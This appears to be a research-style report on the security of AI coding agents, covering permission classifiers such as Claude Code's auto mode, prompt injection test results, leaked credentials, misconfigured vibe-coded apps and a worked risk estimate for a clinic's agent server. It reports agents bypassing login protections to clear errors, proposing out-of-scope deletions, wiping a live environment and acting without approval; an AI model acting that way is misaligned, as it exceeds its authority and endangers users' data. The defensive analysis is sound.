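The best argument for auto mode is that many people approve dangerous actions. For the August study, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding project. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after more than 50 requests.

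The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The experiment supports replacing routine clicking with a classifier, but it doesn't show that a classifier is better than an expert who reviews a few important actions without hurrying.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode. If they used manual approval more often on live systems, where serious harm is possible, serious harm would be more common in manual sessions even if both kinds of review worked equally well. A model graded the harm, and the percentages exclude sessions that the safety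 systems failed to flag.

In a third test, Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, prepared 72 prompt injection attacks and tried each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks bypassed, so auto mode had very little to prevent.

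### The case against relying on it

The programmer Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests for approval do not keep users safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also doubts that any classifier could recognise a malicious software package if a project's instructions included it as a normal part of running the tests. He would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach, and wants more independent tests of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

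A later independent test found a much higher miss rate. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents 128 routine operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. They recorded each proposed action and whether the product's automated checker allowed it. An action counted as out of scope if it affected anything the task's answer key did not permit the agent to change.

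| Product | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. But the checkers often lacked the information they needed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files without saying to delete only their own, and the agent proposed deleting someone else's.

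Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, and resubmitted the same 132 actions. The miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions. Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help.

The 54% for Claude Code is compatible with the 11% in Anthropic's experiment because Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands, whereas most actions in the later test looked reasonable unless the checker knew who owned the files or jobs. Claude Code also wrongly blocked 37% of authorised actions, because the tasks were largely deletions and cancellations, which are a small part of ordinary coding. The 54% comes from only 24 actions, of which Claude Code missed 13, and repeated checks of the same actions gave 10 and 16 misses.

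Anthropic recommends auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise bypass all checks. The company called the first version "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The new default also means that future usage figures shouldn't be compared directly with earlier ones. The earlier shares of 20% and 40% describe people who had chosen to stop approving actions. A session in auto mode is auto-approved in the sense that nobody confirms each action, so the auto-approved share could now rise sharply even if users change nothing.

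### Keys for AI services

Credentials determine what an agent can do beyond the user's computer. Datadog found that in September 2026, nearly half of the organisations that used Google's Gemini had long-lived Gemini keys, compared with 17% of those that used Amazon's Bedrock and had Bedrock keys. Microsoft's Azure creates long-lived keys automatically with each AI resource, and 97% of organisations left that setting unchanged.

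Unlike the other two figures, the Azure figure counts organisations whose developers could use a long-lived key, even if none do. It suggests that few deployers switch off a credential they didn't ask for, but it doesn't show that Azure customers prefer long-lived keys. The rates for Gemini and Bedrock also differ a lot, even though customers of both services have to create the keys themselves.

A thief with one of these keys can run AI models at the owner's expense, and Datadog warns that criminals resell such access. The owner would lose more if the thief had an administrator key for the whole cloud account. Datadog's figures cover all software that calls these services, not only agents.

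### Secrets in agent configurations

Agents also need credentials for their tools, and some users store these credentials in plain text. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 different keys and passwords in MCP configuration files on public GitHub. GitGuardian confirmed only 2,117 of them (8.8%) as valid. It partly blames popular setup guides that tell users to put keys directly into these files.

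The company sells tools that detect leaked secrets and doesn't say how many files it searched, so its count is weak evidence and not a base rate. The secrets also differ in importance. Google keys made up 19.2% of the valid ones, and keys for three web search and data collection services together made up about 34%. Another 14% were PostgreSQL connection strings, which usually contain a database password. That would be about 300 databases, although some may have held only test data or accepted connections only from a private network.

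Madatha found text that looked like a credential at a rate of 3.18% in agent configurations, but such text can be an example or an expired key. Other leaks are harder to find because scanners designed for program code do not cover them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a skill can contain a credential in ordinary written instructions, or print one where the agent will read it.

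Counts of leaked secrets also miss the keys that users store privately. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% needed credentials. While 53% used fixed keys or tokens, only 8.5% used OAuth. The OAuth share was about 30% in Zhou and colleagues' survey, but the survey covered only servers on the internet, and many open-source servers run on the user's own machine.

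### Auto-approval on an isolated machine

In Anthropic's figures, 25% of sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Bypassing them can be reasonable on an isolated machine without powerful credentials, and the figures don't show how many of these sessions were isolated, so 25% can't be treated as the share of sessions that were unsafe.

A single permission rule can be misleading without the rest of the settings. The settings published in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) let Claude Code run any shell command, which a survey of settings files would count as a broad permission. But they also turn on a sandbox, block web access and stop the agent's file-reading tool from opening places where keys are commonly stored. An agent with these settings may pose less risk than one that asks before every command but has an inattentive user and a live database password.

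Default permissions differ between products. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, allows almost every action inside the project folder by default and has no sandbox of its own. OpenCode users can therefore give an agent broad authority without changing a setting, so the share of Claude Code users who override the defaults doesn't apply to OpenCode.

### Coding users and operators of sensitive systems

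Anthropic warns that its findings about Claude Code may not apply to other fields. People who write software can often test an agent's work and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. An operator whose agent sends payments or changes medical records may not be able to do either, and so may supervise it more closely.

Some organisations also set permissions centrally. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that applies an approval policy to every agent. An agent can freely edit a user's project and data folders, but must ask before changing anything else in the user's home directory. Without this rule, it could alter its own configuration and give itself more permissions. One platform's policy doesn't show how common such policies are.

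Anthropic's February study also includes a random sample of 998,481 *tool calls* from outside Claude Code. These are individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and about half involved software engineering. A model classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval, and 73% as having some human involvement. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

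These percentages are shares of calls, not deployments, so an agent that makes thousands of calls counts thousands of times. Anthropic found that the model sometimes marked calls as having human involvement when there was none, so the 73% figure is probably too high. Human involvement was less common in complex work (67% of calls) than in the simplest tasks (87%).

Coding work can also involve sensitive systems. Anthropic's own record of incidents includes a coding agent that tried to change the structure of a live database, and another that uploaded an engineer's GitHub credential to an internal computing cluster. In a later case, auto mode stopped an agent from shutting down hundreds of processors that were training AI models.

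## Why deployers leave out obvious precautions

An owner may leave a database without a password because they don't know it is on the internet, and a warning would help them. Another may have switched the password off because a program couldn't connect. That owner already knows it is off, and needs a way to connect the program with the password on.

The table lists five common causes, with the signs of each and the remedy it calls for.

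| Cause | Signs in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer never knew of the exposure | The owner closes the system soon after a private warning; the system is missing from the owner's records | Tell the owner, and make exposure visible in the product |
| The deployer inherited an old file, system image or tutorial | Old versions; the same odd setting or sample password at unrelated deployers | Correct the source and replace the copies |
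| The deployer removed a protection that blocked the work | A recent version with a safe default, but the protection is off; a change made just after an error | Make the safe setting workable |
| The deployer judged the risk acceptable | A written exception; a refusal to make repairs after a warning | Change what the fault costs, or who decides |
| The deployer left the choice to an AI coding tool | Traces of the tool in the project's history; the same fault in many of its products | Safe defaults in the tool, and checks before publication |

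None of these signs proves the cause. An old version may come from a copied file or from years of neglect, so an odd setting shared by unrelated deployers is better evidence of copying. An internet scan records only the current setting, so an investigator usually needs the history of changes or the deployer's own account to tell the causes apart.

### What system operators report

*Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations* (Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues, 2018) is based on interviews and a survey of people who run computer systems for a living. The researchers interviewed six operators through the chat channel of a German network operators' group and used the answers to write the survey. They analyzed responses from 221 current and former operators, collected in July and August 2017.

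Of those surveyed, 77% said they had misconfigured something in a way that affected security. The share rose to 89% when the researchers listed specific faults, such as missing updates and default passwords. Thirty-one percent had made at least one mistake that led to a security incident.

Operators in the survey also reported what had contributed to the misconfigurations they had come across. Most named lack of knowledge (79%) and lack of experience (76%), and similar shares named working conditions, namely sole responsibility for a system (77%) and insufficient quality assurance (73%). Fewer blamed unqualified leadership (39%) or financial decisions (31%). Among causes in the software itself, operators most often named the use of default settings.

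These figures are shares of operators who had ever encountered each cause, so they can't show which cause produces the most misconfigurations. The respondents were also volunteers, mostly from Europe, and may have judged their own work more leniently than other people's. Weak and default passwords were among the faults they most often reported seeing in others' work, but not among those they most often admitted to. No study covered here has asked the owners of a random sample of exposed systems how the fault arose, so the five causes can't be ranked by frequency.

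### Faults the deployer did not know about

One of the six interviewees, a network engineer at a large public healthcare provider, was fresh out of school and had little training when he misconfigured a firewall and exposed many internal hospital systems. Another operator traced worm infections on his network to a print server that, to his surprise, ran Windows and hadn't been updated for years. Training or a second reviewer might have prevented the firewall mistake, but securing the print server required an accurate list of machines, as does securing the undocumented modems at US water utilities.

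People with no technical training also deploy personal agents. Zheng and colleagues describe three barriers for OpenClaw's non-technical users: they may not understand the risk, may not know what would remove it, and may be unable to make the change. Zheng and colleagues draw on earlier usability research rather than a survey of OpenClaw owners, so they don't show how many people face each barrier. A plain warning can explain the risk, but someone who can't edit a configuration file needs the product to make the change for them.

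How quickly owners respond to an exposure is indirect evidence of whether they already knew about it. In May 2026, reporters examined AI-built applications that exposed internal data, including financial information from a Brazilian bank. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), some went offline within days, after the companies learned of the exposure. Some owners probably hadn't known, though owners who had known might also take an application offline when a reporter is about to publish.

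### Settings inherited from someone else

An operator in Dietrich and colleagues' study described a command from online tutorials that lets every user of a computer read, change and run all the files in a folder. He said nobody with enough experience would use it, "But it's written on the Internet." Guides with instructions to put keys directly into MCP configuration files spread an insecure practice in the same way.

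A deployer can also inherit an assumption built into a protocol, the set of rules by which programs communicate. In *SoK: An Analysis of Protocol Design* (2016, unrelated to the similarly titled survey of attacks on agents), Fiebig, Lichtblau and colleagues argue that "human error" is too shallow an explanation for misconfiguration, because many protocols date from a time when designers expected only cooperative users.

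One example is TFTP, a simple file transfer protocol from 1981 that has no login. Administrators often use it to send new machines the files they need to start up, and it's safe only on a network that strangers cannot reach. Fiebig and colleagues found that the documentation for common TFTP servers was short and precise and suggested appropriate configurations. Yet an earlier study they cite found more than 600,000 publicly accessible TFTP servers in 2014. Some may have held nothing confidential, but good documentation did not keep them off the internet.

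### Protections that blocked the work

A database team leader told Dietrich and colleagues that getting a new system working "is usually more important than figuring out which switches are there". A deployer under that pressure may remove precautions that get in the way. For example, some Jupyter users turned off a newly required password, and some Claude Code users turn off approval requests.

Operators may never switch on optional protections. Fiebig and colleagues argue that protocols designed to resist every conceivable attack often become so complex, and their documentation so inadequate, that operators leave the security features unused. They contrast this with vsFTPd, a file server program with restrictive default settings and short, precise documentation. Its deployers have to make considerable changes before strangers can log in or write files.

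AI coding agents remove protections too. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) traced 1,186 vulnerabilities through the code and history of *vibe-coded* projects, in which a person describes an application and an AI agent writes it. In 100 of the vulnerabilities (8.4%), the agent had fixed a visible error by weakening or bypassing a protection. When one login service kept returning an error, the agent added a second login with a username and password written into the code. The application then worked, so its owner had no obvious reason to look further.

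### Risks that somebody accepted

The healthcare engineer and several colleagues warned their manager about a misconfiguration that needed urgent attention. The manager replied that they were exaggerating and only wanted to buy "fancy hardware". The network would look the same to an outside scanner as one where nobody had noticed the fault. The manager's decision seems to have rested on a view of the engineers' motives rather than an estimate of the risk.

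Few organisations seem to weigh such risks and decide to accept them. A company that did would presumably set money aside for the losses, but only 26 of the 221 surveyed operators agreed that their company budgets for mistakes such as misconfigurations, while 112 disagreed.

Leaving a system open can be a reasonable choice, for instance when it is a public demonstration. Base44, which makes a vibe-coding tool, told Axios that the owners of two allegedly exposed applications had deliberately made them public. A deployer has most clearly accepted the risk when it refuses to act on a warning, as some customers have done when told that their devices were insecure.

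### Moltbook and other applications built by prompting

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular in January 2026. Its founder said he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. On 31 January, researchers found that anyone could read and change its entire production database, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had found the exposed OpenClaw pages, discovered the same fault independently. The database held 1.5 million tokens that would let a stranger post as any agent, tens of thousands of email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained keys for OpenAI's services.

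Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a hosted database service. Websites built on Supabase normally include a key that any visitor can see. This is safe if the owner has set up *row-level security*, rules for which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, and Wiz traced the exposure to that one setting. Moltbook needed several attempts to fix the problem and finished about three hours after Wiz reported it. After the first attempt, strangers could still edit posts.

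Supabase's defaults may be part of the explanation. According to a newsletter by Pablo Stanley, Supabase turns on row-level security for tables created through its web page, but not for tables created with database commands. An AI tool that writes those commands would bypass the safe default. Wiz doesn't report how Moltbook's tables were created.

Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that the company had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications. Several surveys give some idea of how many:

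- In March 2025 Matt Palmer, an engineer at Replit, tested 1,645 applications built with Lovable, a competing tool. The website anintent reports that 170 of them (10%) leaked user data because the server did not check who was asking.
- In Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026), a security company reports that 173 of the applications (16%) had a critical flaw. The sample contained only applications that used Supabase.
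- Deng and colleagues randomly chose 200 live web applications from open-source projects written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable. They found at least one exploitable vulnerability in 91%, and a failure in authentication in 51.5%.

The 98% in Symbiotic Security's title is of little use, because about half of the findings behind it were low severity or informational. The 91% was checked more carefully, since two reviewers had to agree that each vulnerability was exploitable. But it covers many kinds of flaw, and only 11% of the vulnerabilities were in configuration, while the rest were in the program code. The 10% and 16% figures are probably better guides for serious exposures. None of the three surveys tested comparable applications written by people, so they don't show that AI tools do worse.

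A fourth survey, by the Israeli security company Red Access, is larger but harder to interpret. Axios reports that it found 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other assets, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. PPC Land, citing WIRED, describes the 5,000 as applications with essentially no security controls, of which close to 2,000 exposed private data. The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026) describes them as applications that looked corporate, of which more than 2,000 held sensitive data. Both later accounts put the number with exposed data at roughly 2,000, or about 0.5% of the 380,000. This share can't be compared with Palmer's 10% because the 380,000 includes everything the company found in public, even sites that their owners meant to publish.

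In Deng and colleagues' sample, 55.5% of the vulnerabilities broke a security rule that the user had not mentioned, such as checking input before using it. Another 6.1% arose because the agent left a step to the user. One agent saved database backups in the project folder, apparently expecting the user to keep them private, and the user published them on GitHub.

### Whether AI tools write secure configuration unasked

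Deployers increasingly ask AI models to write *infrastructure as code*, files that describe the servers, storage and permissions a program should set up. Any fault in the file becomes a fault in the live system as soon as someone runs it.

In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) gave 100 tasks to 12 model configurations, then ran three scanners on the 1,196 resulting files and on 634 files written by people. Among files of similar size, the models' files produced 3.2 to 3.9 times as many alerts per resource (such as a server or a storage bucket) as the human-written ones. The gap was widest, at 4.9 times, in files with only one resource, which Shaw considers the least likely to be reviewed carefully.

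However, 52 of the 100 tasks asked for something insecure, such as an open port for remote logins, so a model that complied was following instructions. Without those tasks, the models' files still triggered at least 2.4 times as many alerts as the human files. Only 15 tasks left security entirely to the model. On those, the models' files triggered 4.0 times as many alerts, but this fell to 2.5 times when an outside auditor classified the tasks differently. The human files came from just three public collections, which may be better than average, and Shaw counted scanner alerts rather than confirmed faults.

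The gap was smaller in another comparison. In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models, mostly from 2025, to write Ansible installation files for the web server Tomcat, and compared the results with 119 files written by people. On a security scale from 0 to 1, the average across all the files was 0.634. Fifteen models scored below that, but most of them were above 0.6. Each model wrote only one file, so the scores are weak evidence about any particular model. None of the 16 used Ansible's own feature for protecting passwords.

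Asking for security helped only a little in tests of ChatGPT and Gemini. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026) used fault-prone scenarios, and both models wrote fully secure files in only 7% of them. When the request included the word "secure", the share was at most 19%. Without that word, ChatGPT wrote an insecure file but warned the user about it in 17% of cases, and Gemini did so in 37%.

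Detailed requirements worked better, at least for some models. When Konala and colleagues included a published security standard in the request, 4 of the 16 models produced compliant files. The best met 95% to 100% of the standard, compared with 23% to 43% for the human-written files. But the people who wrote those files had not received the same instructions, so the comparison is biased in the models' favor.

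All these rates depend heavily on the scanner. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) gave seven models detailed security instructions. Files from Claude Opus 4 passed 23.1% of the time on one scanner and 92.5% on another.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) suggests that the faults arise because generated configuration often reproduces common practice from public code instead of following security standards. If so, a deployer who uses an AI tool may be copying the same bad examples as one who copies a tutorial, without seeing their source.

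### Whether newer models do better

The evidence up to the summer of 2026 shows little improvement from one generation of models to the next. Veracode, which sells software security tools, gives models coding tasks without mentioning security. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported an average pass rate of 56%, compared with 55% a year earlier. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68%, slightly below the 70% that Veracode (2025) had reported for GPT-5. These tests cover flaws in code, not unsafe settings, and leave out the tools and checks that a coding agent might add.

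Deng and colleagues took 70 of the vulnerabilities they had found, restored each project to its earlier state, and asked an agent to do the same task again. They ran each set-up three times per vulnerability. The first row shows the basic set-up, and each of the other rows shows it with one change.

| Set-up | Runs that repeated the vulnerability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (mid-level model), short request | 26% |
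| GPT-5.6 Luna (weaker model) | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (stronger model) | 26% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 24% |
| Request adds "ready for production" | 11% |
| Agent has a set of security instructions | 12% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 46% |

The mid-level model did much better than the weaker one, but the strongest model brought no further improvement. The wording of the request made a larger difference than the choice of model. Detailed technical instructions made the results worse, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less judgement. Since every task had already gone wrong once, these failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary work.

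In 90 of the 434 runs in which an agent repeated a vulnerability, it recognised the risk but produced the insecure code anyway, often adding only a comment or a warning. A user who can't judge such a warning is unlikely to act on it.

### Careless deployers or unsafe products

Deployers may leave out obvious precautions because they are careless. Some put industrial controllers on the internet despite years of warnings from the manufacturer. Another explanation is that vendors sell products that are most useful in their unsafe state. *Security By Default* (Jansen, 2018) observes that vendors often choose defaults to get a new user running quickly or to demonstrate a working system.

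In the dispute over Red Access's findings, researchers told Axios that some vibe-coding tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting. Amjad Masad, chief executive of Replit, answered that users choose whether an application is public and can change this "with a single click". Both accounts can be true, but a user has to know that the setting exists and matters. Dor Zvi, head of Red Access, said that his own mother builds applications with Lovable and is unlikely to think about access rules.

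Karl and colleagues found far higher rates of open installations for products with insecure defaults. If carelessness were the main cause, similar products should have similar rates whatever their defaults. The default can't account for the whole gap, but a gap that large is hard to explain just by differences in how careless each product's users are.

Carelessness better explains some of the faults that occur when a product is safe by default, because the deployer had to do something to create them. Even then, the vendor shares the blame if the protection blocked legitimate work and the product offered no easy alternative, and an employer shares it for leaving one untrained person in charge of a hospital firewall. The conflict between security and usefulness is sharper for agents than for most earlier software, because an agent becomes more useful with every file, account and command it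 can reach. A vendor that restricts this access by default makes its product less impressive on the first day.

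## Estimating the risk for a planned agent deployment

The measured rates describe systems already deployed. Someone planning a deployment wants to know how likely a particular system that doesn't exist yet is to have a fault. A measured rate can be a starting point, but the planner has to choose a suitable one, adjust it, and make assumptions where no measurements exist.

A hypothetical clinic plans to run an MCP server on its private network so that its agent can search patient records. The manager wants to know how likely it is that strangers will be able to reach the records anyway.

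### State the event and break it into links

A risk estimate needs a specific event, with a time, a person and an action, so that people can agree on whether it happened. One example is "thirty days after launch, a stranger on the internet can search the clinic's patient records through the server without logging in." "The agent is insecure" is too vague to have a probability. Prompt injection and stolen keys are different events and need separate estimates.

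For this event to occur, the server has to be exposed, it has to lack a login, and its tools have to reach something sensitive. The probability is a product:

P(event) = P(exposed) × P(no login, given exposed) × P(sensitive tools, given exposed and no login)

Zhou and colleagues found no login on about 41% of the MCP servers they identified. Every server in their study was exposed, so this rate applies to the second link, the chance that a server has no login given that it is exposed. It is not the chance that a server on a private network is open to strangers.

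| Link | What researchers have measured | What the planner has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Counts of exposed systems, without the total number installed | The whole probability, from the planned network |
| No login, given exposed | Rates for several products | A judgement about which product the new server resembles |
| Sensitive tools, given both | Tool names on reachable servers, and a hand check of some open ones | Nothing, if the planner already knows what the tools will do |

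For the clinic, the third link is 100%, since the server exists to search patient records. This should also lower the second link. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined by hand were tests or demonstrations, so a server with real patient data is probably less likely to be open than the average one.

To see how much this could matter, we can assume that 5% of open servers have sensitive tools, compared with 30% of servers that require a login. Neither figure comes from a study. Of 1,000 exposed servers, about 405 would be open and 595 would require a login. About 20 of the open servers and 178 of the others would have sensitive tools. So about 10% of the sensitive servers would be open, compared with about 40% of all exposed servers.

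### Choose two or three reference classes

No group of past systems resembles the clinic's server in every way. Using several groups shows how much the answer depends on the choice. These three could inform the second link:

| Reference class | Similarity to the clinic's server | Difference | No login, given exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP servers (Zhou and colleagues) | Same kind of software | Many are tests | 41% |
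| Ollama servers (Hou and colleagues) | Owners often intend them for private use | They usually hold no records | 80% |
| Consul, JupyterLab and Ajenti (Karl and colleagues) | Tools for technical staff | They require a login by default | 2.0% |

A rate with the wrong denominator doesn't help, even when the systems are similar. *NoSQL Breakdown*, for example, reports a share of cloud addresses. The stakes for industrial controllers are similar to the clinic's, but nobody has a rate for them.

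### Adjust for the default, the operator, oversight and incentives

The default should change the estimate most, because it has the best evidence behind it. The MCP standard doesn't require a login, so the 2.0% fits the clinic only if it chooses server software that requires one. Otherwise the 41% is a better starting point, though it may be too low because the sample includes servers that their owners deliberately put online behind a login. The clinic's server would be exposed only by accident, and an owner who believes a network is private has less reason to add a login.

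Skill is harder to adjust for, because experts also make these mistakes. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) reports that a person at Amazon Web Services misconfigured the permissions of an agent, which then deleted and recreated a live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. According to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), Summer Yue, the Meta safety director whose agent mass-deleted her email, admitted that she was not immune to overconfidence about agents. Such cases don't show whether experts err less often than beginners, but they are a reason to lower the risk estimate only modestly for a skilled team.

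Oversight and incentives probably help too. The clinic might require a second person to review the configuration, and it could face penalties for leaking medical records. But no study covered here measures how much either reduces the fault rate for agents, so the planner should label any adjustment for them as an assumption.

Such adjustments are easier to make in odds, which are the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. A 40% chance is odds of 2:3. If the manager assumes that a review halves the odds, they become 1:3, which is a 25% chance. Adjusting the odds also never gives a probability above 100%. Doubling a probability of 80% would give 160%, but doubling its odds from 4:1 to 8:1 gives 89%.

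A planner can easily count the benefit of professional operation twice. If the reference class already consists of professionally run systems, lowering its rate because the operator is a professional would make the estimate too low.

### Give a range

| Link | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed (assumed) | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |
| No login, given exposed | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Sensitive tools, given both | 100% | 100% | 100% |
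| Result | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

The low figure for the login comes from the assumed shares of sensitive servers, and the other two come from the scans of MCP and Ollama servers. The middle figure is close to the rate for MCP servers because accidental exposure raises it, sensitive data and a review lower it, and there is no good evidence about which effect is larger.

The highest result is 80 times the lowest. That range is uncomfortably wide, but giving a single figure of 1% would hide how little anyone knows about the first link, the chance of exposure. Doubling that chance doubles the result. The manager has reason to take the ends of the range seriously, even though each requires two low or two high values at once, because a team that is careless with its network may also be careless with logins.

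### Update on evidence about the deployment

Suppose thirty days after launch, the clinic tries to reach the server from outside its network and fails. Assume such a test detects 90% of exposures. It can miss an exposure if the connection comes and goes, as happened with many industrial controllers on mobile networks.

In the middle case, 250 of 10,000 clinics like this one would have an exposed server, and the test would miss 25 of them. The 9,750 clinics without an exposed server would also pass. A clinic that passes therefore has a 25 in 9,775 chance of exposure, or about 0.26%, which lowers the overall estimate from 1% to about 0.1%.

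Evidence can also raise the estimate. If the clinic finds its server listed in a search engine such as Shodan and confirms that the listing is current, exposure is certain and the middle result rises to 40%. Testing the login would then resolve most of the remaining uncertainty. If the server rejects record searches from callers without credentials, the event can't occur by that route until somebody changes the configuration. The choice between 2% and 80% matters mainly to people who haven't yet been able to run that test.

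### How agents differ from the older systems

A useful agent often holds credentials for several other systems, while an open database by itself exposes only its own contents. The estimate for the third link in the chain will therefore tend to be higher for working agents than for older software.

Text can also steer an agent, even if the agent is on a private network. The clinic therefore needs a second chain for prompt injection: the agent reads text that outsiders can write, an injected instruction succeeds, and the agent has the access needed to cause harm. If the manager assumes a 3% chance of harm by this route and the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to harm is 1 − (0.99 × 0.97), or about 4%.

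Success rates from prompt injection tests usually refer to single attempts. In Trajectory Labs' test, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would have about a 9% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists a message once will probably resist it again. But an attacker can learn from failed attempts and write a better message.

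Agents have one advantage over most older systems because some vendors can change the default for many users at once, as Anthropic did with auto mode. Rockwell Automation, by contrast, has had to persuade the owners of its controllers to disconnect them one by one.

That advantage depends on how much of the agent the vendor controls. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, said OpenClaw challenges the idea that one provider must tightly control an agent's model, memory, tools and security. Owners who assemble an agent from separate parts have more freedom, but no single company can correct all their settings. Central control also has a risk, because a bad default can spread to every customer as quickly as a good one.

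### From a fault to harm

The clinic's 1% is the chance that a stranger *could* search the records. For harm to follow, somebody also has to find the server, use it and do something damaging with the results.

The time to a first attack on Karl and colleagues' decoys ranged from under an hour to more than four weeks. Those decoys imitated older software, and tool servers may differ from it.

Harm can also occur without any exposure to the internet, as in two incidents that a scan would have missed. One was the Amazon outage. In the other, which Axios describes, an in-house agent at Meta posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. A second employee acted on the advice, which gave staff access to sensitive company and customer information. Meta said it had no evidence that any employee had looked at the data.

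A manager deciding how much to spend on protection can multiply the chance of a fault by the chance that someone misuses it and by the resulting loss. With a 1% chance of the fault, an assumed 50% chance of misuse and an assumed loss of $2 million, the average loss is $10,000, so a login that takes a few hours to set up is clearly worth adding. The average is a poor guide, though, if one leak of medical records would close the clinic.

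### One deployment and a thousand

A 1% risk means that a single deployment is probably sound. A company that runs many of them faces a different problem. If each deployment has probability *p* of a fault and the faults are independent, the chance of at least one among *n* deployments is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 1,000 deployments independently has a 1% chance of being insecure, the chance that at least one is insecure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%. At 0.13%, the share of open hosts that Karl and colleagues found among products with secure defaults, it is about 73%.

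Independence is often a bad assumption. The company may have copied all 1,000 deployments from one template. If the only possible fault is in that template, either every deployment has it or none does. The next table compares these cases.

| 1,000 deployments | Chance of at least one fault | Average number faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% each, independent | 99.996% | 10 |
| 0.13% each, independent | 73% | 1.3 |
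| Ten templates, 1% each, 100 copies of each | 9.6% | 10 |
| One template, 1% | 1% | 10 |

On average, 1% of deployments are faulty in all three cases, but the number the company finds could be very different. If faults are independent, it should expect to find between 4 and 17 faulty deployments, whereas with one template it has a 99% chance of finding none and a 1% chance of finding 1,000.

Real fleets usually combine shared and independent risks. Suppose 1,000 deployments use a template that has a 0.5% chance of a fault, and each deployer separately has a 0.5% chance of introducing one. At least one deployment is then almost certain to be faulty (99.3%), and there is a 1-in-200 chance that all 1,000 are.

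Shared causes also occur outside company templates. For example, contractors set up the networks of several US water utilities, and Censys found a family of 319 civic MCP servers.

Correlation also affects how many deployments an audit needs to check. A company that checks 100 randomly chosen independent deployments and finds no fault can't rule out a fault rate of 3%, because a fleet with that rate would pass about one time in twenty. But if a shared template is the only source of faults, one thorough check of the template covers every copy.

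### The argument that nobody would be so careless

Some readers may find the high end of the clinic's range absurd because they think nobody would connect a powerful AI to a sensitive system without safeguards. Writers on AI risk have debated this for years. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes skeptics who used to say that "nobody would be dumb enough" to give an AI much freedom. They expected developers to isolate an advanced AI and let it communicate only with trained gatekeepers.

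Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply that an AI with no effect on the world is safe but useless, and that people build AI to affect the world. Companies can earn more from an AI that reads email and browses the web. They also point out that AI companies routinely connect their models to the internet, and that smaller actors attach new models to every tool they can find.

This is the skeptics' position as their opponents remember it. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Facebook, made a related argument himself in a 2019 online discussion, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a machine with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and gain power. LeCun wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended goals without safeguards, and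 compared doing so to building cars without brakes.

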